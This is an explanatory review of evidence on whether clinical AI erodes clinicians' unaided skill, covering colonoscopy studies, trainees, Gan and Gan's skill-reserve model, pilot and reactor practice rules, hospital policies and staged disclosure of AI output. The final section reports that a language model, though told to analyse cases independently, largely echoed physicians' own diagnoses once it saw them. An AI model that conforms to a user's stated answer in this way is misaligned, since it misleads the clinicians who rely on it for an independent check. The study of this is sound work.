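The Norwegian result does not rule out deskilling. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio for finding a polyp after the AI period, compared with before, was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Given a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval corresponds to rates between 23.1% and 30.7% afterwards. The data are therefore compatible with a loss of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one, and also with a gain of more than two. Pedersen and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a five-point improvement while the AI was on, not to rule out a loss afterwards.

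The Polish interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89, so it overlaps with the Norwegian one. An odds ratio of 0.8, which would lower 28.3% to 24.0%, fits both. If AI had the same true effect in the two countries, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, by a rough calculation that ignores the different endpoints. The findings look contradictory mainly because one is statistically significant and the other isn't.

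The endpoints could also explain part of the gap. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, CADe raised ADR from 40.4% to 54.8%, mostly by finding more adenomas under a centimetre, many of them 5 mm or smaller. If endoscopists lose the skill that the software takes over, they should first get worse at finding the smallest growths. A count of polyps of 5 mm or more would miss much of that loss. This would fit the Polish results, where the ADR fell but the number of advanced adenomas stayed the same. A loss confined to tiny adenomas would also matter less to patients, since few such adenomas turn into cancer soon.

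Pedersen and colleagues instead emphasise that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided ADR, whereas in Norway the AI was gone. Any deskilling might therefore wear off after the AI is removed. If so, it might not show up in the Norwegian average, because the last phase combines the first colonoscopies after the removal with others done months later. Comparing each endoscopist's first 30 colonoscopies after the removal with later ones would be a simple check, but it would probably be inconclusive with only six experienced endoscopists.

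Mixed use cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the Japanese endoscopists also alternated between AI and no AI, for three years, without declining.

The amount of exposure to AI doesn't fit a simple account of fading skill either. The Polish endoscopists each did about 40 of the study's AI-assisted colonoscopies, plus some that the researchers left out. The experienced Norwegians each did about 180. If skill declined steadily with AI use, it should have fallen most in Japan and least in Poland.

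But exposure to AI only erodes skill if clinicians come to rely on it, and the experienced Norwegian endoscopists may not have. Their detection did not improve while the AI was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it properly, and report that some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. An endoscopist who ignores the software's marks keeps practising her own search, so her skill is unlikely to fade.

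Chance alone is unlikely to explain the Polish fall, but how much of it the AI caused is very unclear. All three studies are consistent with an effect smaller than six points that appears in some clinics and not in others. They are also consistent with the AI having no effect and Poland having an unusual winter.

### Lost skill or less effort?

Even if AI caused the fall in the Polish study, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that a doctor with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues think that clinicians who get used to AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it, which also sounds more like a loss of effort than of skill.

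van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, describe a third possibility, which they call skill reallocation. An endoscopist who can count on the software to spot polyps may spend less attention on watching each frame and more on exposing the whole lining or deciding which growths matter. They argue that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the AI is absent or wrong. It's a sensible distinction, but the Polish data offer little sign of a benefit from it. If attention had moved to something more useful, detection with the AI on should have risen above the old unaided rate.

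In a letter published alongside that of van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov are more worried. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps when CADe was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov infer that endoscopists start looking for the software's marks instead of for polyps. But the experiment does not show that this habit persists when the software is off, as it would have to in order to explain the Polish result.

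The remedy for a missed adenoma depends on whether the endoscopist could not recognise it or did not look closely enough, although the result for the patient is the same. An endoscopist who has lost the skill needs practice, while one who has stopped trying as hard might perform as well as before on the same day if she knew that a colleague would check her work.

A good test would start by assigning endoscopists at random to work with or without AI for several months, and then switch it off for everyone. The researchers could then compare the two groups in three ways:

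- The endoscopists watch recorded colonoscopies with known polyps and point out what they see. Everyone sees the same video and knows it is a test, so a difference would suggest that the AI users have become worse at recognising polyps.
- They do ordinary colonoscopies while the researchers record withdrawal times and how much of the lining appears on the screen. Rushed or patchy inspections would suggest less effort or a change of habit.
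- A second endoscopist immediately repeats some of the colonoscopies, sometimes with advance warning and sometimes without. The share of adenomas that only the second person finds is a miss rate, which depends much less than ADR on how many adenomas the patients have.

If the AI users matched the others on the video and whenever they expected a repeat examination, but did worse otherwise, the cause would be reduced effort. If they did worse throughout and improved only over weeks of practice, they would have lost skill. The repeated colonoscopies are also needed because the video would not test how well clinicians steer the camera.

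In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating and say the next step is to establish in rigorous trials whether the effect is genuine, but no one has published such a trial.

### People who learn with the AI on

Trainees might never acquire the unaided skill that experienced clinicians could lose. Levartovsky and Kopylov fear that trainees who wait for the software's marks will not develop the search pattern of a good endoscopist. An editorial on the Veterans study, which Calafiore describes, warns that CADe could act as a crutch that hides trainees' lack of skill until they have to work without it.

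Comparing trainees before and after they use AI cannot show whether it harms their unaided skill, because almost everyone improves during training. Researchers need to compare them with people who learned without AI, and test both groups unaided. Skill developed early in a career matters because trainees who finish with a low adenoma detection rate tend to keep it, according to Altal and colleagues. They also report that trainees typically need about 450 colonoscopies before they miss fewer than a quarter of adenomas.

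There is good evidence that CADe helps trainees while they are using it. Altal and colleagues combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, four of them in trainees and one in qualified endoscopists with fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies. These endoscopists found adenomas in 46.2% of patients with CADe and 38.2% without it. One of the five, a 2026 American trial with 16 trainee gastroenterologists, found a smaller and less certain gain, from 35.0% to 40.5%. Altal and colleagues stress that none of the trials went on to test the participants without AI.

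In one of the trials, trainees in Hong Kong who used CADe removed harmless tissue in 52.1% of patients, compared with 35.0% among those who did not. A trainee can use each false mark to practise telling a polyp from normal lining, but only if she makes that decision herself. If she removes whatever the software marks, she learns less and exposes the patient to an unnecessary procedure.

The only study to compare unaided endoscopists by how they had trained found that those trained with AI did better, contrary to critics' fears. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six young Polish endoscopists, three trained with computer-aided detection (CADe) and three trained conventionally. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training, the CADe-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared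 with 30.3% for the conventional group. They also found more sessile lesions (flat growths that are easy to overlook), in 12.5% of patients compared with 7.1%. They spent about a minute longer on each inspection, and the researchers think frequent alerts during training had taught them to look carefully.

This finding is unreliable because the study has 6,000 patients but only six endoscopists, who were not randomly assigned to their training. Orzeszko and colleagues mention that trainees' ADRs have ranged from 14% to 36%. If individuals typically differ from the average by 5 points, two groups of three people would differ by about 4 points by chance alone, so a gap of 5.3 points is unremarkable. The study's confidence interval, 2.9 to 7.6 points, is narrow because it reflects the number of patients and largely leaves out the variation between endoscopists.

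The less experienced Norwegians are a weaker test, since they had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before they first used the AI. They improved while it was on and went back to their earlier level without it, so they neither gained nor lost unaided skill. Their colonoscopies before and after the AI were about 17 months apart on average, and one might expect young endoscopists to improve in that time anyway. The AI could have held them back. But Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' ADR stopped rising after 300 colonoscopies, so the Norwegians may have had little left to gain.

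A randomised trial registered by Syfrah could provide better evidence. It will follow endoscopy trainees who have had no structured exposure to CADe, with one group learning with it and the other without. It will compare their adenoma miss rates at the end of the first year and again after the groups swap. Trainees who learned with AI will then have to work without it, which earlier trials did not test.

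The question is just as open in radiology. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had eight residents score the severity of lung damage on 150 chest X-rays from patients with COVID-19. The residents worked without AI, with an AI they could consult on demand, and with one built into the display. Comparing these conditions shows how much the AI helps residents and how the way they get its answer matters, but not what they could do alone after years of training with it.

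AI seems more promising for teaching than for constant assistance. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (2026), a review, describes a randomised study in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with computer-aided diagnosis averaged 52 points afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* (2025) reports that medical students who trained with AI got better at finding hip fractures, but that another group who trained with it did no better than a control group at reading chest X-rays. The first group had practised on 100 cases and the second on only 15. The same software may have quite different effects in a busy clinic, where clinicians are trying to finish the list rather than improve their skills.

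### Outside endoscopy

There is hardly any direct evidence from other specialties. In the summer of 2026, Sánchez searched four medical databases for studies of AI and clinical reasoning, including studies of unaided performance after exposure to AI. Of the nine main studies in the review, only Budzyń's examined unaided performance after such exposure. The review was not meant to be exhaustive and omits the Japanese and Norwegian studies, but those are also about colonoscopy.

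The mammography experiments with wrong AI advice tested how readers perform with the AI's output on the screen, so they do not show how months of using it affect unaided reading.

The colonoscopy results also may not apply to other work. An endoscopist has only a moment to notice each polyp on a moving image while handling an instrument, whereas a radiologist can look at a film for as long as she likes. A physician who consults a language model about a diagnosis relies mostly on knowledge and judgement. These might fade more slowly than a habit of visual search, or they might fade unnoticed because she has no equivalent of the ADR to track how well she diagnoses alone.

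Hospitals could start collecting the missing data without waiting for a large trial. Before installing an AI, a radiology department could have its radiologists read a set of old films with known outcomes, then a different set of similar difficulty each year afterwards with the AI off. Once the AI is in use, the department can no longer measure its radiologists' starting skill. Departments adopting a language model could run the same kind of test with written cases.

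## How much unaided practice is needed to keep a reserve of skill?

Yearly tests can show whether the unaided skill of a department's clinicians is falling, but not how much skill the department needs or how much practice would maintain it. Gan and Gan built their model to work out both. It applies to any organisation in which people and an automated checker look for the same errors. In breast screening, the checker would be the AI and an error would be a cancer that nobody reports.

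### Skill as a stock that runs down

Gan and Gan treat skill as a stock, K. A share q of it survives from one period to the next, and practice and training add an amount u:

K next period = q × K now + u

Keeping K steady therefore requires u = (1 − q) × K. If staff lose 10% of their skill each period, practice and training have to replace that 10%. Practice here means routine work done without the checker, so the organisation gives up the time the checker would have saved, while training means separate exercises. Both take effect only in the next period.

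The stock affects how well staff can tell errors from correct work. On the d' scale used earlier for rare errors, three sources of evidence add up:

d'² = basic evidence + K + checker

The basic evidence is what people without specialist training would notice. In Gan and Gan's calculated example, the checker's term drops to zero when the checker fails. With false alarms held at 5%, staff detect half of the errors at a d' of 1.6 and 90% at a d' of 2.9.

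Suppose the staff have a skill of 0.48 and their employer could pay for one more unit of skill. If the checker is weak (2.25 on the same scale), the extra unit raises detection from 53% to 64%. If the checker is strong (16), detection rises only from 99.3% to 99.5%. If the checker is unavailable, detection rises from 21% to 37%. An employer with a strong checker therefore gains almost nothing from the extra unit on an ordinary day, and has to justify the expense by the benefit during outages.

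If the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%, a better checker always lowers the everyday value of skill in this way. Below that rate, skill and a weak checker can reinforce each other, because neither is enough alone. Even then, a better checker reduces the incentive to build skill if it can find at least half of the errors without expert help. A mammography AI that finds 90% of cancers easily meets that condition.

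### What happens when the checker fails

Gan and Gan then calculate how much practice three organisations would choose. The organisations differ only in how informative their checker is, and each bears the full cost of every error it misses. After a long spell with a working checker, they end up here:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
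|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

People with no specialist training would detect 12.6%, so the organisation with the best checker has kept very little skill. But it recovers fairly quickly, because it starts rebuilding skill as soon as the checker fails.

In this example, the organisation with the best checker foresees the loss of skill and accepts it, so the loss is not due to complacency. Over the long run, this organisation misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the worst checker. These averages include outages, when the first organisation misses 41.3% and the second misses 23.0%. On these numbers, it is hard to call accepting the loss of skill a mistake, unless errors during an outage do more harm than errors at other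 times.

A regulator or a hospital board might still want to guarantee a minimum level of skill. Requiring enough skill to detect half the errors at any moment adds nothing to the costs of the two organisations with weaker checkers, which already keep that much. It adds about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the best checker. Organisations that bear only part of the harm keep less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm would detect 23% of errors when the checker fails, compared with 50% if it bore all the harm.

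During an outage, staff can also accept more false alarms. If they let the rate rise from 5% to 20%, the organisation with the best checker detects 50.6% of errors at the start instead of 21.5%. In the earlier screening example, the programme would recall 1,988 of the 9,940 healthy women instead of 497, which it might tolerate for a week but not for a year.

### How far the model fits a hospital

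Gan and Gan assume that staff lose 15% of their skill per period and that the checker is down a fifth of the time. They chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data. A hospital AI should be down much less often, which would make practice look even less worthwhile to a hospital that minimises its expected costs.

For clinics, the most important assumption is that work done with the checker on maintains no skill. This might be true of a programmer who approves whatever passes an automated scan, but a radiologist using AI still looks at every mammogram, and an endoscopist still has to steer the camera and inspect the lining. If that work maintains most of their skill, they may need little extra practice to keep a reserve. The Japanese and Norwegian colonoscopy studies, which found no clear fall in unaided detection, are compatible with this.

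The sum for d'² also treats the clinician's evidence and the AI's as independent. Both tend to miss the same faint tumours, so the pair will do worse than the sum predicts. The model also covers only failures that someone has recognised. Outages are easy to recognise, but a screening AI does most of its harm by missing cancers while it appears to work normally. A radiologist needs unaided skill for those cases too, and they can occur on any working day.

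Gan and Gan point out that the reserve of skill for outages can be small or even zero if a second check is available or the decision can safely wait. A clinic can postpone screening colonoscopies for a week if its software fails, but an emergency department can't postpone reading a scan for a clot in the lung.

### Covering the time before training helps

A hospital might plan to retrain its staff if the AI ever fails. The trouble is that skill keeps draining while they train. Suppose staff need a skill of 1, lose 10% per period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure. If they start at exactly 1, they fall to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training takes effect. To have 1 left at the last of these points, they must start with

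1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

In the illustration, staff need a skill of about 2.46 to detect half of the errors without the checker. Multiplying by 1.372 gives 3.37, the skill at which they detect about 60%. So a hospital that wants staff to detect at least 50% of errors throughout the gap needs them to detect about 60% on the day the AI fails. If training took twelve periods to help, they would need to detect 88% on that day.

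The calculation leaves out any skill that clinicians regain by working without the AI during the gap. That is probably too pessimistic for experienced clinicians, who would be practising all day. It is more realistic for a department whose younger staff have never worked unaided. Trainee endoscopists need hundreds of colonoscopies to become competent, and a clinic cannot fit that many into a few weeks.

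### Practice rules for pilots and reactor operators

Two other professions already have legal minimums for recent practice. *Pilot qualification*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires that to serve on a type of aircraft, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in it during the previous 90 days. Those made in an approved simulator count. A pilot who falls short must make three more takeoffs and landings, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine, under the supervision of a check pilot, who must certify that the pilot is proficient.

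Operators of nuclear power reactors have to do more. The code's *Conditions of licenses* requires them to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter, about 11% of a full-time job. Anyone who falls below this must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. According to FindLaw's text of the rule, operators must also complete a requalification programme of up to two years, with a written examination and an annual operating test. Gan and Gan add that the programme includes practising specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary.

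These rules do more to prevent skill loss from long absences than from automation. The pilot rule does not mention flying by hand, and a reactor operator's shifts count no matter how much of the work the control system does. A minimum caseload for doctors could have the same gap. If films read with an AI count towards the British minimum of 5,000 a year, a radiologist could meet it without reading any unaided.

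In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, government auditors found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient at manual flight and was poorly placed to determine how often they did it. Some evidence that this practice matters comes from a study of 126 airline pilots, also cited by Gan and Gan. Recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did, although pilots who fly more may differ in other ways.

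In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested which flying skills suffer by having sixteen pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with more and more of the automation switched off. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft had held up reasonably well. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that they had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of that position is "flat-out intellectual work". The researchers suggest that pilots may retain these thinking skills if they stay mentally engaged while the automation flies.

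The experiment compared levels of automation, not the same pilots before and after years of using it, so some of the difference may arise because navigating without a map is hard for anyone. But Gan and Gan also cite a 1998 review of research on skill decay, which found that unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. If medicine follows this pattern, an endoscopist would keep her ability to steer the camera longer than her ability to decide what she is looking at. A physician who has delegated her diagnostic reasoning to a language model might lose the most skill.

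### Three forms of practice in a clinic

Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three elements from the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided work, a periodic unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would set the minimum by the detection rate the organisation wants, not by hours. That requires knowing how fast diagnostic skill fades and how much a session of practice restores, and nobody has measured either.

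The most obvious way to provide unaided work is to switch the AI off for some patient lists. The colonoscopy studies happen to test this, and their results conflict. After the Polish centres introduced AI, 47% of the colonoscopies in the study were still done without it, a larger share than any hospital is likely to set aside for practice. If the AI caused the fall in unaided detection there, that much unaided work did not prevent it. At the Japanese centre, half of the rooms had no AI, and detection in them did not fall. Perhaps the amount of unaided work matters less than whether clinicians are really trying or find out what they missed.

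Clinicians rarely find out what they missed when they work through a list without AI. A radiologist who practises on old cases with known outcomes can see the answer immediately, and no patient has to go without the AI. She can also practise on far more cancers in an afternoon than she would see in months of screening. Gan and Gan cite a review in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training did, but they caution that exercises may not reproduce the range of cases in routine work. Recorded video can train endoscopists to recognise abnormalities but not to handle the camera.

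The same archive can supply the periodic test. In *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, published by the Association of American Medical Colleges, the physician Robert Wachter notes that airline pilots must pass simulator tests every six months. He suggests building AI tools that sometimes test or coach the user as well as giving answers.

Measuring one person's skill precisely takes a large test. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 films with cancer and 100 without, and detects 50% of the cancers, as in the intermediate organisation. Gan and Gan calculate a standard error of about 0.25 in her d'. At a 5% false-alarm rate, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the healthy films, because she raises only about five false alarms. Adding 300 more healthy films would cut the standard error to 0.16.

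Even the shorter test would take three or four hours at the pace of British screening readers. A department could more sensibly average its whole staff's scores to see whether skill is falling, and use individual scores only to identify people who need help.

### What hospitals have adopted by late 2026

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they were worried about losing their skills. Hospitals have begun to respond, but the policies they have described fall short of requiring a minimum amount of unaided practice.

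The Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York has one of the clearest rules: staff must be able to do a task themselves before they use AI for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. The hospital's medical and information chief, Sam Amirfar, compares this to learning multiplication before using a calculator. The rule applies only when staff start using the AI, so a doctor who qualifies this year could lose the skill over the next five years without breaking it.

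In a review of medical AI, Natali (2025) distinguishes between losing skills already acquired and never acquiring them. Brooklyn's rule addresses the second problem, and several other measures also focus on learners. Dyrda (2026) reports in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* that Banner Health, a US hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it. The AAMC describes a lecturer at George Washington University who sometimes has her students solve problems with their laptops closed.

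*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October that hospitals were adding safeguards to preserve experienced physicians' skills and independent judgement. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that some now design an off switch before they launch an AI tool. The switch is useful only if staff can do the work without the tool. According to a commentary from HFMA, the US association of health finance managers, hospitals should plan for working without AI just as they keep generators for power cuts. Hospitals have to test clinicians' unaided skills as well as their generators, but unlike a generator's power, those skills might decline through lack of use.

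There is still no evidence that any of this preserves unaided performance. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish colonoscopy study, told Lenharo in June 2026 that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. It reports a year-long study of how clinicians at a North American hospital system used an AI that plans radiation treatment. Planning became 15% faster and the clinicians reported more confidence, but after a few months some began to worry, and one said, "My intuition is rusting." The researchers worked with staff on a scheme of early-warning signs of skill loss, steps to contain it and routines for recovering from it.

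The evidence for that loss comes from interviews, workshops and sessions in which clinicians thought aloud. It describes how they felt and worked but doesn't measure how well they would plan a treatment unaided. Still, the hospital's usual measures improved while its staff grew uneasy, so a manager who looked only at those measures would have seen no reason to test anyone.

### Which skills can go?

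Some health leaders think hospitals should let certain skills disappear. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls fearing that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says they no longer need to know how, because the technology can deal with many of those complications. Wachter similarly says he can no longer read a map and does not mind.

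Chehade's example supports giving up a skill once something else can handle the failures it used to cover. For a diagnostic AI, a second AI could catch what the first one misses. But if the two had similar training data, they might well miss the same cancers. A hospital would need to test them together on cases with known diagnoses before it stopped maintaining its radiologists' skill. Until then, unaided practice is most worthwhile where the AI's errors are dangerous and no other check would catch them in time. Tanner reports that Eric Poon of Duke Health was still asking in November 2026 which skills clinicians need to keep.

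### The cost to patients

Switching off a helpful AI so that a clinician can practise may harm the patients seen in that session, and the clinicians who most need to build unaided skill are the ones whose patients gain most from the AI. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists found polyps in about 8 fewer patients per 100 before they had the AI, and 3 fewer after they stopped using it, than they did while using it. The experienced endoscopists' detection was not measurably worse without the AI, because the AI had not improved it.

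Missing those extra polyps may do less harm than the numbers suggest. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, many of the extra polyps found with CADe are tiny adenomas, and endoscopists who use it remove roughly 11% to 39% more harmless polyps. No randomised trial has yet shown that CADe reduces bowel cancer or deaths from the disease. An occasional AI-free list therefore seems easy to defend for an experienced endoscopist, or for a trainee with a supervisor watching.

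In breast screening, unaided practice could mean missing some cancers, because AI support seems to find more of them. In the MASAI trial, reading with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard reading. At that rate, a programme that screens 10,000 women and sets aside 1,000 of them for standard reading, to give its radiologists practice, would find about 1.4 fewer cancers among those 1,000 than it would with AI support.

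In the earlier example, the AI misses 6 cancers per 10,000 women, so it would miss 5.4 among the other 9,000. To make up for the 1.4, practice would have to keep the radiologists' catch rate on those cancers 26 percentage points higher than it would be without practice. That is more than the 20-point loss of skill imagined in the first section, from 70% to 50%. The practice might also help during an outage or in judging the AI's false alarms, but screening programmes would probably do better to have radiologists practise on old films.

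They could also keep live practice and avoid most of the risk of missed cancers by running the AI after the radiologist has recorded her own reading. She would then practice on every case, and the software could still find a cancer she had missed.

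## Does it help to show the AI's answer only after the clinician has decided?

Staged disclosure means withholding some or all of the AI's output until the clinician has recorded a judgement, for example by running the AI only after a radiologist has recorded her own reading. Its main purpose is to reduce deference to the AI. The radiologist searches the film before she knows whether the AI calls it normal, and if she later drops a finding, she has to reverse her own recorded judgement.

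The idea is older than today's AI. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) cites two projects from 1983 whose programs criticised a plan the physician had already made.

### Ways to withhold the answer

In the strictest form of this design, the clinician must commit to an answer before she sees the AI's. A looser form hides the AI's answer until she asks for it, which lets her read easy cases without it, though she can also ask straight away. The output can also appear in steps, for example the region the AI flags, then its answer, then its confidence. When she sees only the region, she still has to decide what it shows, but the marking may draw her attention away from the rest of the image. Some systems show an alert only if the AI's answer differs from hers.

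The opposite risk is that a clinician who has already decided ignores the AI when it is right. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) lists several psychological reasons to expect this. Reopening a finished case takes effort, and people favour evidence that supports their decision. They also tend to regret reversing a decision, even when the reversal improves the result.

### Radiologists who hardly changed their minds

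Fogliato and colleagues tested having clinicians decide before seeing the AI's answer, in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. The AI gave each finding a confidence score and flagged those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the image. The other eight entered provisional answers, then saw the output and could revise.

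Radiologists who saw the AI's answer at once reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer first. The flag's effect is clearest near the 60% cut-off, where a flag appears although the AI's confidence barely changes. The flag raised the chance that a radiologist reported a finding near the cut-off by 24 percentage points if she saw it at once and by 11 points if she had already answered. For findings that need urgent treatment, the order made almost no difference (67% and 65%).

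Committing first therefore weakened the AI's pull, but largely because the radiologists ignored the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers and kept their own answer in about 95% of disagreements. The AI was probably right in most of these. It was right on 94% of all answers, while the radiologists' final answers were right on 90% and differed from the AI's on 11%. If a is the share of answers where only the AI was right and b the share where only the radiologist was right, then

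a + b = 11 and a − b = 4, so a = 7.5 and b = 3.5

On these figures, the AI was right in about two thirds of the remaining disagreements. "Right" here means agreeing with the majority of 10 to 13 other radiologists, and the team deliberately chose images on which those experts had disagreed, so it may sometimes have been reasonable to keep disagreeing with the AI.

The trade-off is clearest on the findings with the least disputed answers. When the AI was right, radiologists who saw its answer immediately were correct 96% of the time, compared with 94% for those who committed first. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its answer immediately were correct 62% of the time, compared with 66% for those who committed first. At these rates, committing first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. Both differences are small enough to be chance, and this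 calculation treats every mistake as equally serious. A hospital that cares most about catching rare, dangerous AI errors could reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy when the AI is right.

The radiologists who saw the AI's answer immediately also seem to have taken disagreement with it more seriously. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who decided first. They also found the AI useful on more images (36% versus 17%).

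Earlier experiments with lay participants gave mixed results, according to Fogliato and colleagues. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to decide first. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which also includes making people request the advice or wait while the program deliberately delays it. Such interfaces improved people's decisions but took more time, and people trusted the AI less and were less willing to work with it. Green and Chen found only marginal gains from asking for a prediction first, and Fogliato found no difference in an earlier experiment.

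### When committed clinicians do change their answers

Other clinicians have been much more willing to change their decisions. The Turkish emergency physicians described earlier ordered a scan in 62% of the readings in which they had first missed a subtle collapsed lung. A collapsed lung is urgent, and a physician can check the AI's mark by looking at one place. The veterinary radiologists were mostly deciding about minor or disputed findings, which gave them less reason to reconsider.

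Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians, who worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven physicians consulted the model from the start. The other 43 first answered using conventional sources, then pasted their answers into the model, which gave its own assessment and compared it with theirs. They could then revise their answers.

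The physicians who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after revising, while those who started with the AI scored 85%. The 3-point difference between the groups was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who started with the AI scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Among those who answered first, scores on these decisions rose after the AI's advice in 52 cases and fell in 12.

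The model alone scored at least as well as either group, so the trial favoured physicians who went along with it. Because the trial measured only overall scores, it provides little evidence about which order catches more of the AI's errors. The way physicians used the model may have mattered more than the order. In the earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, which used the same cases, physicians with an ordinary language model hardly improved. In the new trial, everyone pasted in the whole case and could get a structured comparison. Also, only 8% of its participants had never tried such a tool, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

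Clinicians who decide before seeing the AI's answer can even agree with it more often. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave doctors 82 difficult endocrinology cases and PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone and then again after reading PULSE's output. Three other junior specialists and three residents had PULSE from the start.

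The five doctors who committed to a diagnosis before seeing PULSE's corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors. But their final results were closer to PULSE's than those of the doctors who had PULSE throughout, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 compared with 0.29 to 0.75. PULSE's leading diagnosis was wrong in 35 cases. Going by the reported percentages, each doctor who committed first ended up with the right diagnosis in at most 3 of those cases, while the doctors who had PULSE throughout did so in between 3 and 14.

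Staging should have the opposite effect, but the order may not have caused this result. The groups were small and contained different doctors, and the researchers did not assign them at random. Junior specialists working alone were right only about a third of the time, compared with 57% for PULSE, so they had good reason to switch when it disagreed. Having already finished the case, they may also have focused on PULSE's answer in the second round instead of rethinking the diagnosis.

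In the Milan mammography experiment, wrong AI ratings swayed radiologists almost as often after they had made a first decision as before. This also suggests that deciding first gives limited protection. How much clinicians change their first decision probably depends on how unsure they are and how good they think the AI is.

### Revealing the output in steps

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. After giving a first answer, they saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and then its verdict with a percentage confidence. Each participant saw three examinations from a set of 21. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21, and it gave one of its wrong verdicts with 99.3% confidence.

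Students said they had changed their minds 23.5% of the time after the heatmap and 32.7% after the verdict. For qualified radiographers the figures were 14.3% and 19.3%. Rainey and colleagues then worked out the direction of these changes from the groups' accuracy:

| | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students | +13.0 points | −9.6 points |
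| Qualified radiographers | +14.7 points | −4.3 points |

Both groups thus gained about equally from good advice, but bad advice cost the students more than twice as much.

In examinations with an abnormality, participants' average accuracy fell from 66% to 58% after they saw the heatmap alone, then rose to 72% after they saw the AI's verdict. If a heatmap highlights the wrong part of a bone, people may dismiss the real fracture as unimportant, and they have no verdict yet to compare the heatmap with.

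The rise in accuracy after the verdict is less certain than the fall after the heatmap. Participants gave their first two answers for each image separately, but gave their last answer for the whole examination, after seeing all the images again. A fracture may not be visible from every angle, so accuracy could have risen without any help from the AI. If so, right verdicts helped less than the table suggests, and wrong ones did more harm. No group saw the heatmap and verdict together, so the experiment can't show whether revealing them in steps is better than revealing them at once.

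### When the AI sees the clinician's answer first

Showing the AI's answer second has an extra problem with language models, because the clinician's answer can influence the AI's. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's assessment. Its list of diagnoses still included all three of the physician's in 48% of the sampled cases when the physician's answers were part of the input, compared with 3% when the model had seen only the case.

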